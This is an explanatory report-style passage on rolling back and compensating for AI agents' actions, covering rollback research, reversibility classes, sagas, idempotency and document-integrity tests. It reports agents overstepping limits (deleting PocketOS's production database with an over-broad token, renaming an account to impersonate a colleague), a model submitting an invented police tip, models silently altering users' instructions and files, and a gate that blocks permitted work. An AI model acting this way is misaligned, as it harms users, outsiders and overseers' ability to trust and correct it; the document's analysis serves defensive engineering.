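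*Aegis OS* (2026), a newer design for coding agents, adds such a check. It does a three-way merge of the starting version of the file, the current real file and the agent's version. If two agents have changed the same lines in incompatible ways, it cancels the whole batch before writing anything and returns the line numbers. It can also test the merged files before writing them, which can catch a merge that has no conflicts but breaks the program.

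Most of these tools are for code. *StagedWorkspace* (2026) stages changes to office documents and shows them by row and cell for spreadsheets and by slide for presentations. The owner of a budget can judge changes more easily this way than from a list of changed lines.

### Why agents that roll back need to remember

YoloFS lets an agent roll back its changes mainly to protect the user's files. Other researchers use rollback to help agents finish long tasks, where an early mistake can ruin all the later steps.

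A failed attempt leaves traces in both the files and the model's context, which is the text the model receives at each step, including its instructions, earlier actions and their results. As with coding agents' checkpoints, restoring only one of the two leaves them inconsistent, while restoring both can erase the record of why the attempt failed. A useful rollback therefore restores both and adds a short note about what went wrong.

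### AgentRewind

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this. Each time the agent calls the model, the system saves the context and pairs it with a snapshot of the project folder in a shadow repository. The agent has two extra tools. One lists up to 80 earlier points the agent can return to, and the other returns to the chosen point and requires a note for the next attempt. The system takes the steps before that point from its log instead of rerunning them.

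In one task, the agent had to repair Astropy, a software library for astronomers, and then catalogue image files. Six of the files were broken on purpose and had to stay that way. The agent repaired the library but ran the catalogue program with a wrong setting, which overwrote the six files with valid ones.

One agent carried on and made new broken files, but they didn't match the originals, and it met 9 of 10 requirements. Another started over 26 times. Each restart brought the files back but discarded the repairs, and its last attempt met 8 requirements. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to the moment before it ran the catalogue program, which restored the original files and kept the repairs. It then read in its note that the setting was destructive, and met all 10 requirements.

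Zhuang and colleagues tested the system with GPT-5.4 on 82 long engineering tasks. They also switched off the system's parts one at a time.

| Method | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Carry on without rollback | 62.2% |
| Start again from the beginning, with notes on earlier failures | 78.0% |
| AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| AgentRewind without restoring the files | 43.9% |
| AgentRewind without restoring the context | 65.9% |
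| AgentRewind without the note | 51.2% |

An incomplete rollback can be worse than none. An agent completed fewer tasks when its context was rolled back but its files were not, or when it was rolled back without a note, than when it carried on without a rollback. Many of the checkpoints described earlier let the user restore the files or the conversation separately, and few write a note.

Part of the 25.6-percentage-point gain over carrying on would come from any second attempt. The gain over starting again, which needs only the original files as a checkpoint, is 9.8 points. The researchers also designed the 82 tasks themselves, and many involve operations that are hard to reverse, where rollback can help most. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing test with 89 tasks, AgentRewind raised the share completed from 78.7% to 83.1%, or about four more tasks.

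After each failed attempt at one of the 82 tasks, a checking program reported the first requirement the agent had missed. Everyday work often has no such program, so an agent that treats a failed attempt as a success has no reason to undo it.

The study also tested advance approval by a second, much smaller model, which could block any action it classified as unsafe. This lowered GPT-5.4's success rate from 62.2% to 34.1%. A better reviewer might block fewer useful actions, but the result fits the argument in *GOEX* that it is easier to judge an action by its outcome than in advance.

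AgentRewind would not fully protect the four files. Its snapshots leave out `.env` and other secrets, so a rewind wouldn't restore `.env` if the agent deleted it. They also leave out the main `.git` folder, so a rewind doesn't reverse a hard reset's effect on the branch.

### Rollback-induced reflection

In AgentRewind the agent decides when to go back, but an agent that keeps repeating a mistake may not realise that it is stuck. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, add a reviewer, which is the same model in a separate call. It examines the work whenever the agent asks to go back, and otherwise every four to eight steps. After each review that lets the agent continue, it rates the urgency of the next one from 0 to 1, and a formula turns the rating into a number of steps:

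steps until the next review = 4 + (1 − urgency) × 4

An urgency of 0.75 means a review after five steps, and an urgency of 0 means one after eight.

If the reviewer decides to roll back, the model first looks for the part of the work where the mistake probably happened. It then picks the latest point in that part before the obstacle appears, so the agent keeps as much good work as possible.

After a rollback, the agent's memory keeps the goal, facts about the surroundings, what earlier attempts achieved and why the last one failed. It leaves out the agent's current situation, because the rollback has changed it. For example, the memory would keep "the third cabinet contains a spray bottle" but not "I am holding the spray bottle", which would be false after the restore.

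In the example, an agent in a simulated household had to put a soap bottle on the toilet. It had searched three cabinets and put a spray bottle on the toilet by mistake. The rollback returned the spray bottle to its cabinet, but the memory still had a record of what was in all three cabinets, so the agent went on to the countertop and found the soap bottle there.

Yu and colleagues used three models to compare their method with five others in this household, in simulated science experiments and on GAIA, a set of questions that require searching the web and working with files. Averaged over the three tests, their method beat the best alternative by 3.04 to 6.57 percentage points, depending on the model. With one of the models, DeepSeek-V3, they also tested each part of the method alone on the science experiments. The full method succeeded in 76.8% of the experiments, rollback without the memory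 in 69.4%, and the memory without rollback in 70.5%.

These results are weaker evidence about files than AgentRewind's, since two of the three tests take place in simulated worlds. On GAIA, with the strongest of the three models, the method scored about two points lower than Reflexion, which restarts from the beginning with a written lesson. The researchers think the 24-step limit left too little room to benefit from going back.

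The memory can also do harm, because a rollback undoes the agent's actions but leaves wrong explanations in its notes. In another household task, the agent had to clean a cloth, but it had already picked up a hand towel and could hold only one thing. Every attempt to take the cloth produced the message "Nothing happens." The reviewer attributed the failure to the objects, and the memory recorded that the agent couldn't use the cloth. A later rollback went back far enough to empty the agent's hand, but the false note remained. The agent picked up the towel again and failed after 100 steps.

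*Planarian* (2026) instead restores the agent's environment but not its context, so every failed attempt stays in the context in full. AgentRewind completed 65.9% of tasks when it worked this way, instead of 87.8%, but Planarian is a different system, so this doesn't show how the choice affects it.

Another problem is that a running program may still have the newer version of a file in memory and keep using it after the file is restored. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) saves the programs' memory together with the files and restores both in 1.86 milliseconds on average, fast enough for an agent to go back after almost every step.

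## Which effects lie outside the files, and can they be undone?

Restoring files does not undo an agent's other changes from the same run. Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to switch the shop's prices from dollars to euros, but the agent changes the currency without converting the amounts. It edits `prices.csv`, makes the same change in a table in the shop's database, emails a quote to a customer, and pushes a commit to a public GitHub repository. The commit also contains `.env`, the file with the database password. An hour later, the owner notices the mistake and restores the project folder from a checkpoint.

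| Effect | What the file restore does | What else the owner needs to do | What stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit to `prices.csv` | Puts the old text back | Nothing | Nothing, if nobody has used the file |
| Change to the database table | Nothing | Write the old prices back from saved values or a database backup | Orders that customers placed at the wrong price |
| Email to the customer | Nothing | Send a correction, and perhaps honour the quote | The customer has read the wrong price |
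| Pushed commit with the password | Changes only the folder on the owner's computer | Change the password, then clean up the repository | Other people's copies, and anything they did with the password |

Some checkpoints cover more than files. Replit's, for example, can include a development database. But no product can make a customer forget a message. For most of the effects in the table, the owner has to compensate for the effect instead of undoing it, which means spending money or losing goodwill, and leaves a trace. Cancelling the underpriced orders and refunding the customers settles the accounts, but those customers still know that the shop cancelled their orders.

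### Why a leaked password stays leaked

If the owner deletes `.env`, commits the deletion and pushes it, the file disappears from the newest version of the project but remains in the earlier commit and in every clone. Running `git show` with that commit's identifier and the file's name still prints the password. `git revert` also leaves the earlier commit intact.

The owner can go further by rewriting the history with a tool such as `git filter-repo`, which builds new versions of the affected commits without the file, and then replacing the remote branch with a forced push. This cleans only the copies the owner controls. Existing clones and forks (copies of the repository under other people's accounts) keep the old commits, and the hosting service may still serve those commits to anyone who knows their identifiers. A colleague who pushes from an old clone can also bring the password back.

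Changing the password should come first, because it makes every copy of the old one useless, including those the owner doesn't know about. Automated programs search public repositories for passwords and access keys, so it is safest to assume somebody has the old password even if the commit was public for only a minute. The owner can then check the database's access log for strange logins between the push and the change. If someone downloaded the customer records in that time, changing the password can't undo it.

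The change also creates a problem for later restores. Any earlier checkpoint that includes `.env` contains the old password, so restoring it will cut the shop's software off from its database.

### Five classes of reversibility

Waghmare and Sufi sort agents' actions into five classes by what it takes to recover from them. The examples in the table are based on their labels for tools that agents call through MCP.

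| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The action changes nothing outside the agent | Listing the changes in the Git index |
| R1, restorable | The agent or its user can put back the recorded earlier state, and no outsider has seen the change | Making an ordinary Git commit |
| R2, compensable | A known further action leads to an acceptable state at a limited, known cost | Creating a database table |
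| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or an unknown amount of effort | Closing a browser tab |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the consequence or make up for it | Sending a message to an outsider |

An action with several effects gets the class of its worst effect. Deliberately sending content to outsiders is always R4, even if the sender can delete the message later. No backup can lower that class. In the shop example, the edit to `prices.csv` is R1 because of the checkpoint, while the email and the push are R4.

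The tool for changing a database row is also R4, although a saved copy of the row would often be enough to undo the change. It is R4 because a tool is classed by the most damaging thing it can do, and this one accepts almost any database command. A company that reliably saves the old values first can give a particular use a lower class if it records the reason.

The classes are more lenient for notifications. If an agent moves a deadline in a project planner that automatically emails the whole team, the action counts only as a deadline change, which is easy to reverse. But someone may already have cancelled a trip because of the email. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that this boundary needs clearer rules.

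They also use text typed into a web form to show how much a class can depend on circumstances. Reopening a closed tab restored unsaved text in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. A rich text editor, which has buttons for bold and italics, lost its unsaved text in all three browsers. If the page saved every keystroke in the browser's storage, the text survived in all three. "Close tab" can therefore be harmless or destroy an hour of writing, and an agent can't tell which from the tool's name.

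Waghmare and Sufi gave draft labels to 536 tools from 20 MCP servers. Of the 203 that change something, 115 were labeled R4 and only 31 R1. Sufi later reviewed a sample that included all 31 R1 tools, and 30 of them moved to a higher class. An AI model had proposed most of the ratings in this review, and Sufi approved them in batches, so the review doesn't establish which labels are right. It does suggest that tools labeled "restorable" rarely keep that label once a reviewer considers who may have seen a change and who can reverse it.

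### What a database undo can leave behind

Waghmare and Sufi also tested undo in SQLite, a database program that many apps use to store data. After an agent's tool made a change, the researchers reversed it and compared the database's tables and rows with the originals. They ran each test on two small databases, and both gave the same result every time.

| What the agent did | What happened next | Attempted undo | Result |
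|---|---|---|---|
| Created an ordinary table | Nothing | Delete the table | Everything as before |
| Created a table with the AUTOINCREMENT setting | Nothing | Delete the table | An empty internal table stays |
| Created a table | Someone added a row to it | Delete the table | Everything as before, but the new row is gone |
| Changed a row | Nothing | `ROLLBACK` command | No effect |
| Changed a row | Nothing | Write back the saved value | Old value restored |
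| Changed a row | Someone edited another row | Write back the saved value | Old value restored, later edit kept |
| Changed a row | Someone edited the same row | Write back the saved value | Refused, later edit kept |

AUTOINCREMENT makes SQLite number new rows without ever reusing a number. SQLite does this by keeping the highest number so far in an internal table, `sqlite_sequence`, which it creates when first needed. Deleting the agent's table leaves `sqlite_sequence` behind, empty. The leftover table is harmless in normal use, but the database isn't exactly what it was, so creating a table counts as compensable, not restorable.

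`ROLLBACK` failed for a different reason. A database can cancel a transaction only before committing it. The agent's tool commits each change before it reports back to the agent, so by the time anyone wants to cancel, no transaction is open and `ROLLBACK` does nothing.

Writing back the saved value worked because the researchers added a condition. In the shop's database, such a command could look like this:

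`UPDATE prices SET currency = 'USD' WHERE item = 7 AND currency = 'EUR'`

The undo statement changes item 7 only if the currency is still the one the agent wrote. If a colleague has since set it to Swiss francs, no row matches the condition and the colleague's choice stays. The harness must read and save the old values before the agent's change, much as it must copy a file before an edit.

The worst of the seven cases was an undo that deleted the new table after somebody had added a row to it. As with whole-file restores, the undo brought back the original state exactly but destroyed later work. The researchers also tried a guard that checked for new rows first, and it left the table in place.

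### Holding an action back until it is safe

Engineers faced the problem of irreversible outputs long before there were AI agents. In a 2002 survey of ways to restart crashed computer systems from checkpoints, Elnozahy and colleagues call it the output commit problem. Computers that exchange messages can all return to an earlier state together, but they can't undo printing a page or paying out cash. So before the system releases an output, it must make sure that no later crash can force it back to a state in which the output never happened. Usually it does this by saving enough data to rebuild the state that produced the output, and each output has to wait for that save.

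An agent's user needs a stricter rule, which is to hold the output until someone has checked the work. The bank needs a record of the payment after a crash because the payment was right. But when an agent run goes bad, the payment itself may be the mistake, and saving the state that led to it doesn't help.

A harness can arrange this with a queue. When the model calls the email tool, the harness stores the message, reports it to the model as waiting, and sends it only after a person or a checking program approves the finished run. The shop owner would have seen the quote next to the changed price list and could have deleted both. Many mail programs do this on a small scale by waiting a few seconds before they send.

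Railway, a company that hosts apps and databases, holds changes to a customer's setup until the user deploys them. According to Abdelwahab's post on the company's blog, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, these "staged changes" are collected in a list and include additions, removals and new settings. Railway's dashboard instead waits 48 hours before deleting a project or a storage volume, and the user can cancel until then.

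Queues suit actions whose result the agent doesn't need right away. An agent that asks a customer for a delivery date can't plan the delivery until the message is sent and the customer replies. If the harness falsely reports that the message was sent, the agent may base later steps on a reply that nobody gave. An agent with a shell can also bypass the queue and contact an outside service directly with `curl`, a common program for sending web requests, unless the harness blocks the shell's network access.

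### Sagas, or compensating one step at a time

Work that can't wait in a queue needs a plan for compensation. In 1987, Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed one, called a saga, for database jobs that run for hours. A database can make a job all-or-nothing by locking the records it uses until the job ends, but a job that runs for hours would keep others that need those records waiting. A saga divides the job into short steps that take effect immediately and pairs each step with another that compensates for it. If the third step fails, the system compensates for the second and then for the first.

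A compensating step reverses the effect of one earlier step rather than restoring the whole earlier state. If a step reserved a seat on a flight, the compensating step cancels that reservation. It must not write back the old number of free seats, because other people may have booked in the meantime. The saga therefore avoids overwriting other people's changes, as a whole-file restore can, but other people can see the job half finished. A customer could load the shop's website just after the agent changed the prices and place an order before the compensation ran.

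The order of the steps matters a lot. If the shop's agent changes the file and the database first and leaves the email and the push until last, a failure in the early steps leaves nothing to make up for outside the company.

Several agent systems build on sagas, and *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes two of them. In SagaLLM, a language model writes the compensating actions while it plans the work, and the system runs them in reverse order if something fails. STRATUS, whose agents repair faults in cloud services, splits each repair into limited transactions. An "undo agent" lists the executed actions and reverses them if a measure of the problem's severity shows that the repair isn't working.

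Both depend on noticing a failure. In the shop example every tool reported success, so nothing would have triggered a saga's compensating actions. When a language model writes the compensating action, as it does with the undo commands in GoEx, that action can also rest on the same misunderstanding as the original.

Kang and colleagues' own system, POLAR, looks for the way back before the agent acts. A person first writes down how each tool's effects can be reversed, for example that cancelling a booking makes up for making one, minus a fee. When the agent wants to make a change, POLAR searches these rules for a sequence of steps that would reverse it and checks whether the conditions for them hold at that moment. Each step gets a score between 0 and 1:

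- An exact reversal scores *w*, the rule author's confidence in the rule.
- A compensation scores *w* × (1 − *loss*), where *loss* stands for what the user can't get back.
- An action that uses something up for good, or has an effect outside the system, scores 0.

The whole sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR blocks the action if this is below 0.80. Suppose the author is 95% confident in the cancellation rule. If the fee counts as a loss of 0.1, the score is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855 and the agent may book. If it counts as 0.3, the score is 0.665 and POLAR blocks the booking. If POLAR averaged the scores instead, nine harmless steps could outweigh one irreversible step.

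The tests used simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company, with six models. POLAR raised the average task completion score in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and setting. It helped weaker models most with airline bookings, where Llama 3.1 8B's score rose from 0.29 to 0.47. Stronger models often did worse with POLAR, and Qwen3.5-27B's score on the shop tasks fell from 0.38 to 0.17. A customer who asks a shop to change an order usually wants the change, but a gate that blocks every action it can't reverse may prevent it. Under rules like these, the shop's agent could never send a quote, even a correct one. The scores measure completed tasks, not prevented harm, so they can't show whether the protection was worth the lost work.

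### When a restored agent pays twice

A restore can also cause a new external effect. Suppose an agent pays a 400-euro invoice and marks it as paid in a spreadsheet. It then makes mistakes in the next task, and the user restores the files and the conversation to a checkpoint from before the payment. The spreadsheet now lists the invoice as unpaid, and the model's context has no record of the payment, so when the agent reads the spreadsheet, it pays the invoice again.

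Ordinary software guards against this with an idempotency key, a unique code sent with the request. If the payment service receives the same code twice, it returns the first result without paying again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) explains why this can fail with agents. A language model writes the request anew each time, whereas a conventional program repeats it exactly. If the code depends on the wording, "Invoice 118, March" and "March invoice no. 118" produce two codes and two payments. A code based only on the supplier and the invoice number would be the same both times.

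A more general protection is for the harness to record every external action outside the checkpoint, so that a restore doesn't erase the record. Before the agent pays, the harness looks for a matching entry. If it finds one, it gives the agent the earlier result or asks the user. The harness should write the entry before it sends the request and add the result afterwards. If the machine crashes in between, the entry without a result is a warning to check with the bank whether the payment went through before trying again.

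ACRFence, a 2026 design by Zheng and colleagues, records irreversible effects and uses the record to limit what an agent may retry after a restore, according to Waghmare and Sufi's summary. The difficult part is deciding whether two actions are the same, because a second payment of 400 euros to one supplier may be a dangerous repeat or may settle a separate invoice.

Wang and colleagues note that agent frameworks often don't record which effects they have already released. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions and found more research on storing and retrieving that information than on recovering from errors in it. They argue that people should be able to trace every external commitment back to the stored information that authorised it. Then, if a stored price turned out to be wrong, the owner could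 find every quote that relied on it.

The record of external changes can be short even when the run is long. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a repository. Logged in as an administrator, the agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and then waited for 81 turns. The renamed account and the misdirected message were the only external changes among the 98 actions in its log. Restoring the agent's memory would not have reversed them, but a person with a list of these changes could have repaired both in a minute.

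A restored agent may also make the same decision again. Wang and colleagues had Claude analyse 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, most of which were trying to answer research questions. Claude judged that returning the agent to the moment before its error would have been enough in 35 of them. In 56, it attributed the failure to a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again. These labels come from a model and the tasks had few external effects, so the results are weak evidence about payments. They are consistent with AgentRewind's result that agents need a note about what went wrong.

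### The PocketOS database

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, an agent deleted the company's production database. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* gives the founder's account, written while the data still seemed lost.

The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in a test environment. When a login failed, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted the company's systems. It searched for an access token, a code that lets a program act on a user's account, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to manage web addresses, but it gave full access to the account. The agent sent Railway a single deletion request with `curl`, and the production database was gone nine seconds later.

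The backups seemed to be gone too. Railway stored them in the same volume as the data, and warned in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups. The newest copy Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

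The restored database had no record of customers who had signed up in the past three months, but Stripe, the company that processed the payments, still had their accounts and kept billing them. A restore had again reverted one system but not another, and Crane expected the clean-up to take weeks.

On 27 April, Crane posted that Railway had recovered the data, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. Abdelwahab writes that the customer was back with all its data. Railway also keeps off-site "disaster backups" for every customer, even those who haven't set up backups, though the post doesn't identify these as the source of the recovered data. The agent's request had made the ordinary backups look unavailable in the dashboard.

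Recovering the database could not undo the weekend's disruption. The rental firms had already begun emergency work by hand, and any bookings they had entered since Friday presumably had to be merged with the recovered data. For more than 30 hours Railway couldn't tell Crane whether recovery was possible, so Crane had to act as if it were not.

Railway's 48-hour delay for deletions would have prevented all of this, but it applied only to deletions made in the dashboard. Requests from programs took effect at once. Railway has since extended the delay to those requests and to the backups. The two accounts disagree about whether Railway offered a way to limit what a token could do. Crane writes that it didn't, while Abdelwahab lists narrower types of token that already existed and concedes that the website didn't make the choice obvious. Each side has an interest in its own version, but they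 agree on what the agent did and that no delay applied to its request.

When asked to explain the deletion, the agent listed the safety rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. This explanation, which Crane calls a confession, is weak evidence of what caused the deletion because the model composed it afterward. But it does confirm that a written rule against destructive commands was no substitute for a token with limited permissions.

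### A false tip to the police

Someone else happened to have a copy of the data PocketOS lost, but when an agent gives false information to an outsider, there is no copy to restore.

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was testing its Claude Haiku 4.5 model by having it invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder and had a form for tips to the Philadelphia police. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026), which quotes the company's report, the model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area", although the page contained no description of a suspect. It also named the street, offered to be contacted and submitted the form.

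Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but it had not forbidden forms. A false tip deletes nothing, so a rule about destructive actions can easily miss it, as would a filter for `rm -rf`. It is still R4 in Waghmare and Sufi's classification, because it delivers content to an outsider.

Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days later. Anthropic told the police on 7 October. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police had not known about the tip and then found it in the website's records. The site had marked it as spam and never forwarded it to an investigator.

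Resetting the test environment on the evening of 18 July would not have withdrawn the tip. The only remedy was to tell the police it was false, which works best before anyone acts on it. The delay did no damage because of a spam filter that Anthropic didn't control. Without the filter, detectives could have spent two months looking for a witness who didn't exist, or told a grieving family about a new lead. The police called the delay unacceptable.

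Anthropic judges in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that this and similar cases had minimal real-world impact, which is a fair description of the outcome. But it also switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This is a precaution against a model submitting another form, which the recipient may read the same day.

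## What happens when nobody notices a bad change?

Anthropic didn't discover the false tip to the police for 72 days, and errors in files can stay hidden just as long. People restore a checkpoint only once they know something is wrong, and a restore can repair less the longer that takes.

A bad change that nobody notices can become impossible to undo, because many checkpoints expire after a few days or weeks, and some sooner. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an agent, OpenDev, whose undo log drops its oldest entries when it is full, so the copy from the morning can be gone after a busy afternoon. Backups usually last longer, but every backup made after the mistake contains it, so no good copy is left once the older ones are gone.

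People also keep using the file while the bad change goes unnoticed, so a restore would erase more of their later work, and they will have made more decisions that it can't reverse.

### One wrong figure, found at three different times

Suppose a café owner records the café's payments in `ledger.csv`, one per line. On the morning of 2 March, an agent rewrites all the dates in a uniform format. In one line it also changes a February payment to a coffee supplier from 2,310 to 3,210 euros, so the file now overstates the café's costs by 900 euros.

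| Found after | What has happened since | What the repair involves |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | Nobody has used the ledger | Restore the saved copy and redo the dates |
| One week | The bookkeeper has added 40 payments and sent the bank a summary of February's costs | Correct the line, keep the new payments and send the bank a new summary |
| Three months | The ledger has 500 new payments, the owner has filed a tax return and has put off buying an oven, and the checkpoint is gone | Find the supplier's invoice, correct the line and every total that includes it, and file an amended return |

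Restoring the file solves the problem after an hour, but after a week it would delete 40 payments, so correcting the one line is better. That is easy if the bookkeeper knows which line is wrong, but he or she probably knows only that the total doesn't match the bank's. The size of the gap is a clue, because swapping two neighbouring digits always changes a number by a multiple of nine.

After three months, even an intact copy of the ledger from 2 March would be useful mainly for looking up the correct amount. Most of the work of fixing the error is outside the ledger, and no correction can undo the months the café went without the oven.

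Wang and Qi (2026), in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, measured what a change does before anyone reverses it. They had a program revise the standing instructions of an AI customer service agent for a simulated airline. While the revised instructions were in use, the outcome changed in 17% of the 50 test tasks, beyond the normal variation between runs. Some outcomes improved and others got worse. Restoring the old instructions could not change the outcome for customers the agent had already served.

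### Twenty edits in a row

In April 2026, researchers at Microsoft published DELEGATE-52, a test of whether language models keep a document intact through a long series of edits. It covers 52 kinds of professional document, including accounts, recipes, program code, crystal structures and music notation. The researchers tested 19 models.

To check an edit automatically, a program normally needs a correct answer to compare it with, and writing thousands of these by hand is expensive. The researchers avoided this by following each edit with an instruction to reverse it. For example, a model might split a ledger into separate files by type of expense and then merge them back into one file in the original order. If it does both correctly, the result matches the original, so any difference means the model made an error.

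The model handled each request in a new session, without seeing earlier requests. If an edit would destroy information needed to reverse it, such as the original order, the instructions told the model to save that information in an extra file. After ten edits and ten reversals (20 interactions), a program written for each kind of document compared the content with the original, ignoring harmless differences in layout.

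By the end, three leading models of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, had lost or corrupted 25% of the content on average. GPT-5.4 scored 94.3 out of 100 after the first edit and reversal and 71.5 after the tenth. Python code lost less than 1% on average, according to Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, a later clarification by the researchers.

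GPT-5.4 kept 91.4% of the content in documents of about 1,000 tokens, the pieces of words that models process, but only 59.9% in documents of 10,000. It kept more than 87% when it repeated a single edit and its reversal ten times, compared with 67% when the edits varied. Someone who tests a model on one kind of edit may therefore overestimate how well it preserves documents.

The researchers also gave four of the models tools for running code and writing files. All four did slightly worse with the tools, and GPT-5.4's final score fell from 71.5 to 68.3.

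### Sudden losses

Average scores fell smoothly, but scores for individual documents usually did not. A model often made several edits almost perfectly, then lost 10 to 30 points or more in one edit and its reversal. Drops of at least 10 points made up 80% to 98% of the total loss, depending on the model. The table shows the share of runs with at least one such drop.

| Model | After 1 edit and reversal | After 5 | After 10 |
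|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.5% | 26.6% | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.7% | 40.4% | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.9% | 42.5% | 55.2% |

Most runs with Gemini 3.1 Pro never had a large drop. But a user who stops checking because the first few edits were fine may miss a later one that ruins the document.

The better models' errors were also harder to see. Weak models mostly dropped content, which makes a document shorter. With Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, missing content accounted for only about a quarter of the loss. The rest was still in the document but wrong, like the 3,210 euros in the ledger.

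### What the 25% does not measure

In its clarification, Microsoft calls DELEGATE-52 a stress test. It measures how well models preserve content, not whether they complete their tasks or users are satisfied with the results. Nobody checked the documents between steps, and the software around the models was simpler than a commercial product, which may add its own checks and specialised tools. Microsoft expects these checks and tools to reduce the damage. That is plausible, but Microsoft sells products of this kind and gives no figures for them.

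The scores also can't show whether the edit or the reversal went wrong, because the program compared documents only after both.

### Silent changes by newer models

DELEGATE-52 tested only models from early 2026 or before. Tests of newer models show that they still make changes nobody asked for, but those tests use different tasks, so they don't show how far the 25% figure has fallen.

Wu and Wu (2026), in *The Last Mile Is the File*, gave three agents 170 editing tasks with spreadsheets, presentations and text documents. Codex, running GPT-6 Sol, made the requested change in all 50 of the simplest tasks. But in 8 of the 20 simplest tasks that used spreadsheets, it also made a hidden sheet visible. That is harmless if the sheet lists categories, but not if it contains salaries and the file goes to a customer.

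Another agent, WorkBuddy, reportedly replaced a formula for an average with the formula's result at the time. Even someone checking carefully that same day can miss such an error, because the number is correct until the data behind it changes.

On the 50 hardest tasks, no agent met every requirement even once. But one missed detail counts as a failure, and nobody has yet judged independently how many of the files were good enough to use.

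In *I Know Better Than You*, AlShikh (2026) tested 15 models on 145 business requests, such as writing down payment terms that the user had already negotiated. In 42.8% of cases, Claude Opus 5.5 weakened or altered the user's instructions without mentioning it. Claude Fable 5.2 did this in 29.7% of cases, and the other 13 models averaged 5.8%. The models were writing new drafts, not editing saved files, but a user who files such a draft unread has the same problem as the café owner. When challenged about 65 of these changes, the Claude models admitted in 75.4% of cases that they had substituted their own judgement. Asking can therefore help, but users will only ask if they already suspect a change.

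### Why asking for a reversal is not a restore

When a user asks a model to undo its edit, the model reconstructs the old text instead of copying it back. In DELEGATE-52, GPT-5.4's documents lost nearly 6% of their content on average after a single edit and reversal, and in about one run in seven the loss was at least 10 points. Restoring a saved copy of the file would have scored 100 every time.

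The comparison is somewhat unfair to coding agents, because they often still have the old text in the conversation. But even GPT-5.5 undid changes exactly only about half the time in OpenAI's test. An agent that can complete a task may also fail to recover when something goes wrong. In *UndoBench* (2026), agents completed 83.5% of tasks when there were no faults. When the researchers introduced faults into tasks the agents could otherwise complete, the agents recovered in only 46.7% of those tasks.

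Wang and Qi compared the two methods directly on their airline agent. When they put back a saved copy of the old instructions, the agent behaved as it had before, within normal variation. When they instead generated new instructions to reverse the change without a saved copy, the share of tasks with the same outcome as before the change was 16 percentage points lower than normal variation would explain. Wang and Qi tried only three such reversals, and they work for Uniphore, whose platform keeps old versions for this purpose, but an exact copy does have an obvious advantage over a reconstruction.

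Asking an agent for a repair can introduce an error into correct work. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tested what agents do when someone falsely tells them that their finished work is wrong. Depending on the model, they damaged the work in 12.5% to 60.1% of runs. A user who suspects a mistake should first compare the file with a saved copy, and save the current version before asking the agent to change anything.

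### Counts, totals and checksums

The café owner can find many silent changes by running a short script before and after the agent. The simplest check counts the records, and another adds up the amounts. Neither result should change when an agent only rewrites dates.

| Silent change | Number of payments | Total of all payments |
|---|---|---|
| The agent drops a payment of 120 euros | 1 lower | 120 euros lower |
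| 2,310 euros becomes 3,210 | Same | 900 euros higher |
| The agent books a payment under the wrong supplier | Same | Same |

A total for each supplier would also reveal the third error. Counting alone is a weak check on the better models, because most of the damage the two Claude models did in DELEGATE-52 was wrong content rather than missing content.

Checksums suit files that should not change at all, such as bank statements or last year's closed ledger. A checksum is a hash, the same kind of short code that Hermes uses to detect hand edits. The command `sha256sum statements/* > sums.txt` saves a checksum for each file in the folder, and `sha256sum -c sums.txt` later reports every file that has changed or disappeared. The list needs to be stored where the agent can't write, or the agent could update it along with the files. A checksum wouldn't help with `ledger.csv`, because the new dates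 change the checksum even if every amount is right.

The time between these checks has to be shorter than the time the saved copies are kept. If copies last 30 days and the owner checks the ledger at the end of each quarter, they won't find an error from the first day of the quarter until two months after the last good copy has expired.

### Comparisons that understand the file format

Git can show line by line what changed in a CSV file or a program. A modern Word or Excel file is a compressed package, so by default Git reports only that the two versions differ. To find a silent change in one of these files, a program has to open both versions and compare their contents, such as cells, formulas, hidden sheets and styles. Such a comparison would have revealed the newly visible sheets and the lost formula that Wu and Wu describe.

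The comparison also has to ignore differences that don't matter, or users will soon stop reading the results. *WordInferBench* (2026), a test of agents that edit Word documents, uses a program that converts measurements to the same units before comparing them. The program also treats bold text the same whether the bold comes from a style or direct formatting. It then checks separately whether the agent made the requested change and whether the content the agent should have left alone is unchanged.

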